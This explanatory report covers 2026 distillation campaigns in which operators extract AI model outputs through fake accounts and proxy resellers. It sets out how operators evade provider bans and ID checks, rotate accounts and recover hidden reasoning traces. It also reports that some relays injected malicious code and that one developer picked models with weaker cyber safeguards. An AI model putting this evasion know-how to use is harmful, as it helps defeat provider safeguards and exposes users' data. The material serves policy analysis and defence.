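# Coordinated fake-account campaigns against AI services: detection, attribution and information sharing between AI companies and governments

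## What these campaigns are and why AI companies object

A coordinated fake-account campaign against an AI service is an effort by one operator, or a few working together, to collect a model's answers in bulk through many accounts that hide who is asking, usually to train a competing model on them. The targets are providers, companies that offer an AI model through an app, a subscription or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model directly. In February 2026, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google all described such activity, and US officials have publicly blamed Chinese developers for it. Most of the public evidence comes from these accusers.

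### How one model trains another

The training method, called distillation, uses the outputs of one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) credits the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean and describes it as a staple technique for getting small, cheap models to perform nearly as well as large ones. In the early form, the student trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term now also covers training on the text that a model returns to a customer.

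Suppose a developer sends a teacher model this prompt: "A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" The teacher replies that 85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, that one hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and that the train arrives at 16:15. The developer saves the prompt and reply as a pair for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of good answers. Software feeds the prompt to the student model, measures the probability the student assigns to the teacher's reply, and adjusts the student's internal numbers to raise that probability. A single pair changes almost nothing, but tens of thousands can change how the student handles questions that were never in the set. Providers measure the size of most campaigns in exchanges, each made up of one request and its response.

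A buyer of access can collect marks as well as answers. A developer can have its own student model attempt a task several times and ask the teacher model to mark each attempt against a list of criteria. The developer then uses the marks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which software adjusts the student towards whatever scored well. The student can learn this way without seeing anything the teacher wrote. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using Claude as a marker in this way, and said that such operators also collect tens of thousands of tasks for their students to practise on.

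The most contested material is the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. In the train example, the trace would contain the intermediate steps, which help a student with the next timetable question far more than the answer "16:15" does. Providers now usually hide these traces or show only a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes summarising as a defence that makes saved conversations less useful for training another model. It also alleges that several Chinese developers recovered fuller traces anyway.

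### Permitted use, breach and concealment

Plenty of distillation is open and allowed. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions. DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model lets anyone train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Even providers that keep their models closed allow some exceptions. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, for example, forbids customers to use its output to develop competing models "except for a Permitted Exception".

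Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give customers ownership of the outputs but forbid them to resell the service or use it to train competing models without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain a similar ban and also prohibit "model extraction". A company that trains a rival chatbot on the replies breaks its contract even if it pays its bills, but if it signed up under its own name, the provider at least knows whom to suspend or sue.

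Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for campaigns that are covert, unauthorised and industrial in scale, and says that they typically depend on fake accounts created with stolen credit cards, logins and API keys. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar distinction in July 2026, calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objecting to large-scale, hidden distillation (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Neither gives a threshold for scale. Some conduct is also hard to classify. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have opened an account or agreed to any terms.

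Developers in China have no open route to Claude because Anthropic does not sell commercial access there, for what it calls national security reasons. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argues that the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees would prefer. Chinese firms had been gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so the new rule also barred any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic listed distillation among the uses it feared. Russia, North Korea and Iran were already off limits too, as Dawn reported in *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

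Anyone in China who wants to use Claude therefore has to pose as a customer from somewhere else or go through a proxy service, an intermediary that resells access and conceals the real user. This applies to a programmer fixing a website as much as to an AI laboratory. A disguised account is good evidence that somebody evaded the regional rule, but it doesn't show how they meant to use the answers, which accounts for much of the difficulty of detection.

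### From Alpaca to the disclosures of 2026

Early distillation of chatbots was cheap and quite public. In March 2023, a Stanford group (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*) took 175 instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model generate similar ones, producing 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning a small Meta model on those pairs took three hours and cost less than $100. Five members of the group then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89. The test was small and covered only single questions, and the group warned that Alpaca seemed more prone than OpenAI's model to making things up. They published the recipe but prohibited commercial use, in part because OpenAI's terms ruled out developing competing models.

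Suspicions of covert distillation arose after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that competed with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited "substantial evidence", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Neither OpenAI nor Sacks gave details. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their R1 paper that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts. They conceded that R1's base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as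 saying that some of those pages held many answers from OpenAI's models. Outsiders could not check this account against the training data, which the paper did not include. The accusations became specific in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo describing "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google reported extraction attempts against its Gemini models the same month, and on 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extraction involving some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges.

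### What the providers complain of

Part of the complaint is about money. OpenAI's memo accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that American laboratories had developed. Anthropic's customer help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, says more mildly that people who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using Anthropic's infrastructure and investment to build its competitors. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that American developers spend billions on computing power and try to earn it back through subscriptions and API fees, which works only while customers cannot get the same abilities elsewhere for less. Customers have no reason to pay those fees if they can download a good distilled model instead.

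A second worry is safety. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and run further checks around the models. A student model trained on the answers may gain the ability to help with such requests without learning to refuse them. Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. If that is right, filtering out the dangerous questions would not be enough. But the finding comes from the company making the complaint, and the student model's developer can also add safeguards. Sokhansanj argues that nobody yet knows how much distillation removes safeguards, or whether freely downloadable models already offer the same help, and would like a US government testing centre to find out.

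The most influential complaint in Washington concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead in computing power, and a laboratory that can copy abilities through an API needs less computing power to catch up. Anthropic says that observers wrongly take fast Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed, when that progress depends in significant part on American models. It adds that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. These claims are in slight tension, because distillation must save enough computing power to undermine the controls but use enough for the controls to limit it. Both can be true, but to what extent depends on how much distillation improves a rival's model, which is hard to measure from outside. Smuggling is another way around the controls, and Just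 Security cites a senior US official's belief that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

### Whether the practice is wrong

It is doubtful that the providers own what the operators take, although words like "theft" suggest they do. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright largely does not cover model outputs, so it is unclear what a provider has to license. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that a prompt alone generally involves too little human contribution for copyright, and it rejected arguments for changing the law to counter foreign distillation. Philipp (2026) also finds infringement unlikely under existing law in *From Prompt to Clone*. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*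 likens distillation to reverse engineering, where a rival studies how a product behaves without seeing its internal design.

The remaining legal option is the contract, which is weaker than it looks because it binds only those who agreed to it. If a user posts Claude's answers online and a competitor trains on them, the contract doesn't bind the competitor. Henderson and Lemley add that courts may refuse to enforce terms whose purpose is to keep competitors out. They observed in December 2024 that developers had suspended accounts under such terms, but none had yet sought damages or an injunction.

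Trade secret law offers the providers a better argument. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* sets out the theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions, and that the owner has chosen to release it only through controlled access. Sokhansanj replies that ordinary outputs are hard to call secret because anyone with an account can get them. In July 2026 he conceded that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full, non-public reasoning, but said there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained such reasoning. If the allegation is true, his reply is much weaker for those campaigns.

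For Sokhansanj, the clearer wrong is how operators get access, through false identities and by evading bans. This seems to be the providers' strongest objection, since paying with a stolen card is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers. However, it does not apply to a competitor that distils a model under its own name, even though that competitor raises the same concerns about investment and safeguards.

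Critics also accuse the providers of hypocrisy, since they built their models largely on other people's writing, mostly without asking. The New York Times and other publishers have sued OpenAI over this. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably sceptical reaction when Anthropic made its accusations public. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Two months later he admitted in court that his own company, xAI, had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models (Semafor, *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models*, 2026). His admission supports the view that American firms also distil their competitors' models.

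Just Security answers that the campaigns involved deliberate evasion through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can take AI companies to court in the United States, and that the government has a security interest regardless of who behaved worse. The first point is awkward for Anthropic because its own methods of obtaining material have also been challenged. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the case, a US district court found the training itself highly transformative, which counts towards fair use. Liability arose from the way Anthropic had obtained its material, which included hundreds of thousands of pirated books, and it settled in 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Sokhansanj draws a similar distinction for distillation, between learning from something and the way it was obtained. Applied evenly, that distinction supports the learning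 by both Anthropic and those running the campaigns, but counts against the way both obtained their material. The point about courts is stronger, because the authors who sued Anthropic were paid, while a judgment against a laboratory in Beijing would be much harder to collect.

The accusers also stand to gain commercially, because a rule against distillation would hold back their competitors, including small American developers who build open models. Sokhansanj warns that new rights over outputs would let the leading laboratories keep learning from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). This counts against a purely commercial motive, although a company might give up those sales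 to keep a rival further behind. Commercial motives do not establish whether the campaigns took place, but they are a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check. Accusers have not always provided it. Johnson noted that when Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, he did not explain how the government knew.

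## How operators obtain accounts and hide the source of their requests

Suppose a programmer in Hangzhou wants Claude to help her repair a website. She uses WeChat or Alipay to buy credit in yuan from a proxy service, usually called a "transfer station" in China. She then sets her coding software to send requests to the service's server, which is outside China, instead of to Anthropic's. The server forwards her request to Anthropic through one of the service's own accounts and sends back the answer. Anthropic sees a customer somewhere like Singapore.

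The market for proxy access operates openly on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which draws on desk research and informal conversations. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that Anthropic and the White House were wrong to describe proxy networks as something a few Chinese laboratories had designed for extracting models. She says the laboratories are a handful of customers in a much larger market.

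### The chain of intermediaries

A transfer station seldom creates its own accounts. It gets them from merchants who register accounts in bulk or acquire other people's. These merchants depend on specialists. Some supply foreign phone numbers to receive sign-up codes, others supply overseas payment cards, and engineers study Anthropic's software to detect changes in its checks.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes two ways around this check. One is to submit AI-generated fakes, and the other is to use agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit real people to complete it. She cites as a precedent Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises, where a black market sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. She doesn't estimate how many Claude accounts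 have passed the check this way. The people recruited also risk having their face images and documents reused to open fraudulent bank accounts.

The station itself is easy to set up. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, and found that 11 ran on open-source software for managing many access keys behind a single interface. Individuals with no verifiable identity operated 15 of the 17, and only one service had a company registration in China. Operators spend most of their effort maintaining access, by replacing accounts before the provider flags them and spreading requests across the rest.

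In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that operators reach models by several routes. Some requests go straight to the provider's own API. Others go through cloud companies that host the model, or through aggregators, which offer many providers' models through one interface and automatically obscure details about the user. On those routes the intermediary holds the customer's sign-up and payment records, so the provider has less to examine. The agencies add that Chinese developers spread their requests over several routes and switch automatically when a provider blocks one.

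Almost no one owns the whole supply chain, so when Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the merchants who supplied them and the station's customers remain. Qian says a new proxy can be running within hours.

### Why access is so cheap

Providers bill API customers by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Qian found that stations typically charge one yuan for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, and puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) gives the same range for the wider illicit market, although Okta sells identity-checking software and so has an interest in the problem. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, by a Chinese citizen, describes dozens of Taobao sellers charging a tenth to a fifth of official prices.

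Part of the discount comes from the providers' own offers. Anthropic's Max subscription costs a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more out of it than $200 would buy through the API. Suppose the full allowance would cost $2,000 at API prices. A reseller who divides it among several customers at 15 percent of list price gives them an 85 percent discount, collects $300, and keeps $100 after paying for the subscription. Companies that sell flat-rate plans count on most subscribers leaving much of their allowance unused, but the reseller uses nearly all of it. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, AI laboratories similarly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers.

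Resellers also collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API accounts, buy other people's unused quota, and exploit corporate and educational discounts. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the free part of this supply in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*. They searched GitHub for projects that turn free access to a chatbot or coding tool into an API for other software, and found 513, of which 93 percent dated from 2026. In the code, they traced 1,588 separate paths to 64 AI services. About a fifth of the paths could choose among accounts or rotate them, so an operator with several accounts can draw on several free allowances. The four most common sources were the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT, so Chinese providers are also unintentionally giving away computing power. The team left out paid subscriptions and ordinary API accounts. It also counted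 code rather than traffic, and many GitHub projects have few users.

Resellers pay almost nothing for some of their access because it is stolen, though Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from accounts opened with stolen cards. Okta reports that a software architect found a $25,000 charge for use he had never authorised, and that another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. Small developers are also at risk. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the market had made him more cautious about putting his own AI applications online, because people in it can now profit from finding one he has left unprotected.

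### Whether customers get the model they pay for

A station can save more money by sending requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as Claude's. The customer has no direct way to check. Researchers' estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services in late 2025, covering 24 endpoints, each sold as a particular model. They sent every endpoint the same queries and compared the replies with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. This flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints as mismatches. One service charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open Chinese model. When the team tested the method on endpoints it had built itself, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real.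 Not all of them were downgrades, since an endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini most resembled the full GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of medical exam questions. It scored 83.82 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the three resellers. The fingerprints for this model matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the team suspects that the resellers were serving the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Qian instead cites the gap as a sign of widespread model swapping across 17 proxies, but the team tested only three.

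A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The team chose questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong, then compared each reseller's score with the official one. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices gave noticeably different answers, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With groups this small, chance could produce such a gap about 7 percent of the time. When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result on whether answers differed noticeably had changed for 7 of 35 pairings of reseller and model. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and the team's account balance at one of them confirmed that it had been charged for the surplus.

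An industry brief, BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), found much less substitution. Over 14 days, 10 of 171 reseller endpoints showed any sign of it, and only 2 of 149 showed the sign repeatedly. The three samples differ too much to average. Wu and colleagues, for instance, required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which rules out many stations that serve China. Substitution happens, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is on Taobao.

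A laboratory collecting answers for distillation may pay for 100,000 from Claude Opus, receive a good share of them from a small Qwen model, and train on them all, so it has good reason to check what it buys. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers already run quality checks on answers to detect countermeasures by the provider. Those checks might also detect a dishonest reseller.

### Who the customers are, and why the mixture matters

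The users Qian lists are university professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists, firms that route internal work through a station, and people who build the API into their own products. Nobody has counted them, but academic papers give some evidence about researchers. Zhang and colleagues examined the code published with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called commercial language models used a shadow API. They then traced those services across GitHub to 187 papers, most of whose authors were at institutions in places such as China where access is restricted. Some of these researchers may have published findings about a model they never used.

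Ordinary customers are almost certainly the great majority, since few organisations train large models. Those organisations could still account for a much larger share of exchanges than of customers. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign alone reached nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day.

Both kinds of customer can share the same accounts, which makes extraction harder for a defender to block or measure. If a laboratory sends a fifth of the requests handled by a station with 1,000 accounts, and the station spreads traffic evenly, each account carries one extraction request for every four ordinary ones. A provider that bans all 1,000 accounts also cuts off the students and programmers, and one that counts all the traffic as extraction overstates the campaign's size fivefold. Laboratories can also share accounts with each other. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool that Alibaba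 used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which laboratory was responsible for what.

Bans on ordinary users may also help the market grow. Users on Chinese social media often report that Anthropic suspended them without warning even though they had used a foreign phone number and payment method, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Someone who loses a carefully maintained account has a good reason to try a transfer station, where the operator is responsible for replacing banned accounts.

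### Three ways to acquire a model's answers

The most direct way for a developer to get training data is to send its own requests through accounts it controls or rents. It can then choose every question and target its own model's weaknesses. The drawback is that the provider can see the requests. Anthropic says that Alibaba first used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. It says that when it banned these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

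A developer can also buy conversations that other people have already had. A transfer station has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so its operator can read and keep everything. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 such relays through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops, collected 400 free ones, and planted Amazon cloud credentials as bait. Seventeen relays touched the credentials, and nine inserted malicious code into the answers. These relays were a small minority, and the results are evidence of theft and tampering more than of storage. As Wu and colleagues point out, a customer cannot detect an operator who saves conversations but returns correct answers.

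The records are useful because a programmer's session with Claude contains a real task, the surrounding code, the model's attempts, and often some evidence of which attempt worked. A laboratory would otherwise have to invent such tasks or pay people to write them. But the buyer can't choose the questions, and the records may include only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Several Chinese developers have said that stations offer cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian reports this but says that systematic harvesting and sale remain unverified. Later in the same article she writes that the data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets, which is stronger than her evidence supports. Her evidence is several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear indication of where the outputs came from.

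Anthropic has since named SenseTime as a buyer, and says the conversations came from intermediaries that had logged them, such as third-party apps and routing services. By Anthropic's account, SenseTime also used Claude directly, to write the software for its distillation work and to launch and monitor training runs. If the allegation is right, it answers the question Qian left open, at least for one company. But Anthropic did not name the vendors or say how many conversations were sold.

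The third way is to run a proxy service. Anthropic says MiniMax set one up through a shell company that has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose who owns it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. A distiller running such a service would have customers who pay for the tokens and supply realistic questions, and would know which model produced the answers.

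The inference about purpose is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. People use transfer stations to get American models they can't buy directly, so a station run purely for profit might well offer the same catalogue. A company with a reputation to protect might also hide its ownership of such a business, whatever the purpose. Records from the service in MiniMax's training data would be much better evidence, but Anthropic published no such records. Outsiders also can't investigate the shell company's ownership without its name.

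Data collection through purchased logs or controlled resellers is harder for a provider to detect than direct extraction. A programmer in Hangzhou who uses a reseller to get help with her website is sending an ordinary question. The conversation becomes training data only when the reseller saves it and uses or sells it, so the request itself may contain nothing for the provider to detect.

### Whether the market will outlast restrictions

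Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the US government can do much about this. He argues that extraction is an offshoot of a market that students, developers and firms already pay for, and that their money will sustain it under anything short of an outright ban. He wrote this in early July 2026, just after the government lifted export controls that had effectively made Anthropic's Fable model unavailable to everyone. He thought grey-market sellers were probably already working to get Fable to customers in China.

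Events since then fit his prediction. By September the NSA, CISA and FBI were saying that Moonshot had extracted significant amounts of Fable data to train its Kimi K3 model, although this does not establish that the data came through resellers. The market has continued even though individual stations are fragile. Four of the 17 stations that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote up their results.

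Still, the market could survive but become smaller and more expensive. Providers fund much of the discount through free credits and flat-rate plans, which they can change without help from the US government. If stations had to pay close to list price, many of their ordinary customers would probably leave, so stations would have fewer logs to sell and a laboratory would have less ordinary traffic to hide among. Uren doesn't consider this possibility. A well-funded laboratory might keep buying despite the higher price and reduced cover. Cutting the discounts would also make it harder for providers to win legitimate customers, whom they attract with free trials and generous subscriptions.

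Restricting access is another option, between open sale and an outright ban. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and it reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. That is encouraging, but it also supports part of Uren's case, because Anthropic keeps distillers out by turning away most paying customers.

Uren sees more promise in penalties against named companies. Alibaba is more exposed to US penalties than an anonymous Taobao seller, who has little to fear from them, because its shares are listed in New York and it operates in the United States. He expects trade politics to get in the way. In June, he notes, the administration held off putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Even if the US government became more willing to impose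 penalties, a company worried about them could close its own fraudulent accounts and buy logs from a vendor instead.

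## The campaigns disclosed so far and what the numbers measure

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published eleven counts of extraction activity on their models. All eleven come from the providers' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and each provider decided for itself which requests belonged to a campaign.

Google published the first count on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts whose breadth suggested an attempt to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name any company, and it described extraction attempts by businesses and researchers around the world. Every company named in the table below is Chinese, so the table may omit much of the activity.

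Anthropic published counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax eleven days later. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June about Alibaba, whose campaign it called the largest known distillation attack against Anthropic. Anthropic's September threat report gave counts for five companies. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a July campaign, and Johnson gives the figures in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

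| Accuser | Company named | Period (2026) | Exchanges | Accounts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | None | Not given | Over 100,000 | Not given | Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe replies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
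| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding and tool use |
| Anthropic's June letter, via ChinaTechNews | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | Claude's capabilities in general |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000, plus a second group of unstated size | Reasoning traces of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
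| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay | Reasoning traces of Opus |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces of Opus |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Reasoning traces of Opus 4.8, later cyber skills |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Training data built from its own users' sessions |
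| OpenAI, September, via Johnson | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | 1 to 28 July | 16,000 on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 on those two days, 15,000 by 28 July | Hidden reasoning |

The table omits several accusations that came without usable counts. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime and, for a second time, MiniMax, but gave no number of exchanges for either. That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and said that together they had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. One of the six, StepFun, appears in none of the providers' counts. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless. The ministry also described distillation as a common practice that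 American companies use too, but that argument does not defend the use of fraudulent accounts.

The US government also gave no figures when it accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. It also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to a summary in OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. In its September report, Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, an older line of Claude models, but not Fable. Anthropic's published findings therefore do not confirm the government's claim, though the company may have had reasons to leave out any use of Fable by Moonshot.

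OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, used a different measure, the number of accounts banned. OpenAI was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, with a marked rise over the summer, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Bans are a poor guide to how much anyone extracted. An operator who opens 500 accounts a day and loses them all within hours adds 3,500 bans to the weekly figure, but may have collected very little.

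### What the operators wanted

In February, Anthropic described Moonshot and MiniMax as mainly interested in Claude's abilities as an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek's campaign was far smaller. Unusually, its operators asked Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

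By September, reasoning traces had become the main target. Anthropic accused Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu of collecting them, and alleged that Alibaba used them to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Alibaba's requests focused mostly on software engineering, long tasks for agents, and kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

Zhipu also wanted to give its GLM 5.3 model cyber skills. Before the model's release, its researchers turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately weak program. They first tried to get solutions from Fable but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the top model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic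 says Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker than Fable's. If so, Fable's safeguards kept Zhipu from using Fable for this work but did not stop it from getting training material from other models.

### Customers who unknowingly used Claude

Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of presenting Claude's answers to customers as the output of their own models. Resellers sometimes do the opposite and pass off a cheap model as Claude.

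Moonshot's servers took questions that customers had sent to Kimi, forwarded them to Claude through fraudulent accounts, and displayed Claude's replies as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of these requests over ten days, most of them to Opus. They came through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning traces from them for training.

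DeepSeek was more selective. Anthropic says DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged those customers, and relayed some of their requests to Opus. Anthropic does not say how many. The selection suggests that DeepSeek wanted training data, because a company that was only short of computing power would have less reason to pick out programmers, whose sessions are especially useful for training.

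Some of the relayed material was very sensitive. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person the cameras had tracked was behaving abnormally. An engineer for a large Chinese state-owned company exposed working login credentials. Anthropic also received live credentials for a Russian government database through DeepSeek, from someone handling data for an agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. These users presumably did not expect an American company to receive their files when they chose a Chinese model. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying, and thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware of it.

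Xiaomi instead saved its customers' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to those customers. Many of the sessions had reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, and they contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to gather such sessions, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Companies also extend free trials to win customers, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

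Anthropic published no logs for the relay cases. Customers who kept Kimi's answers could in principle compare them with Claude's, using the kind of fingerprinting that Zhang and colleagues applied to resellers, but Anthropic did not say which ten days to check.

### What one exchange can be

An exchange with an agent usually covers much less than a full question and answer, because the agent's software sends a new request after nearly every step. Fixing a bug might take 40 exchanges, most of them to read a file or run a test. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to fewer than 4 million tasks.

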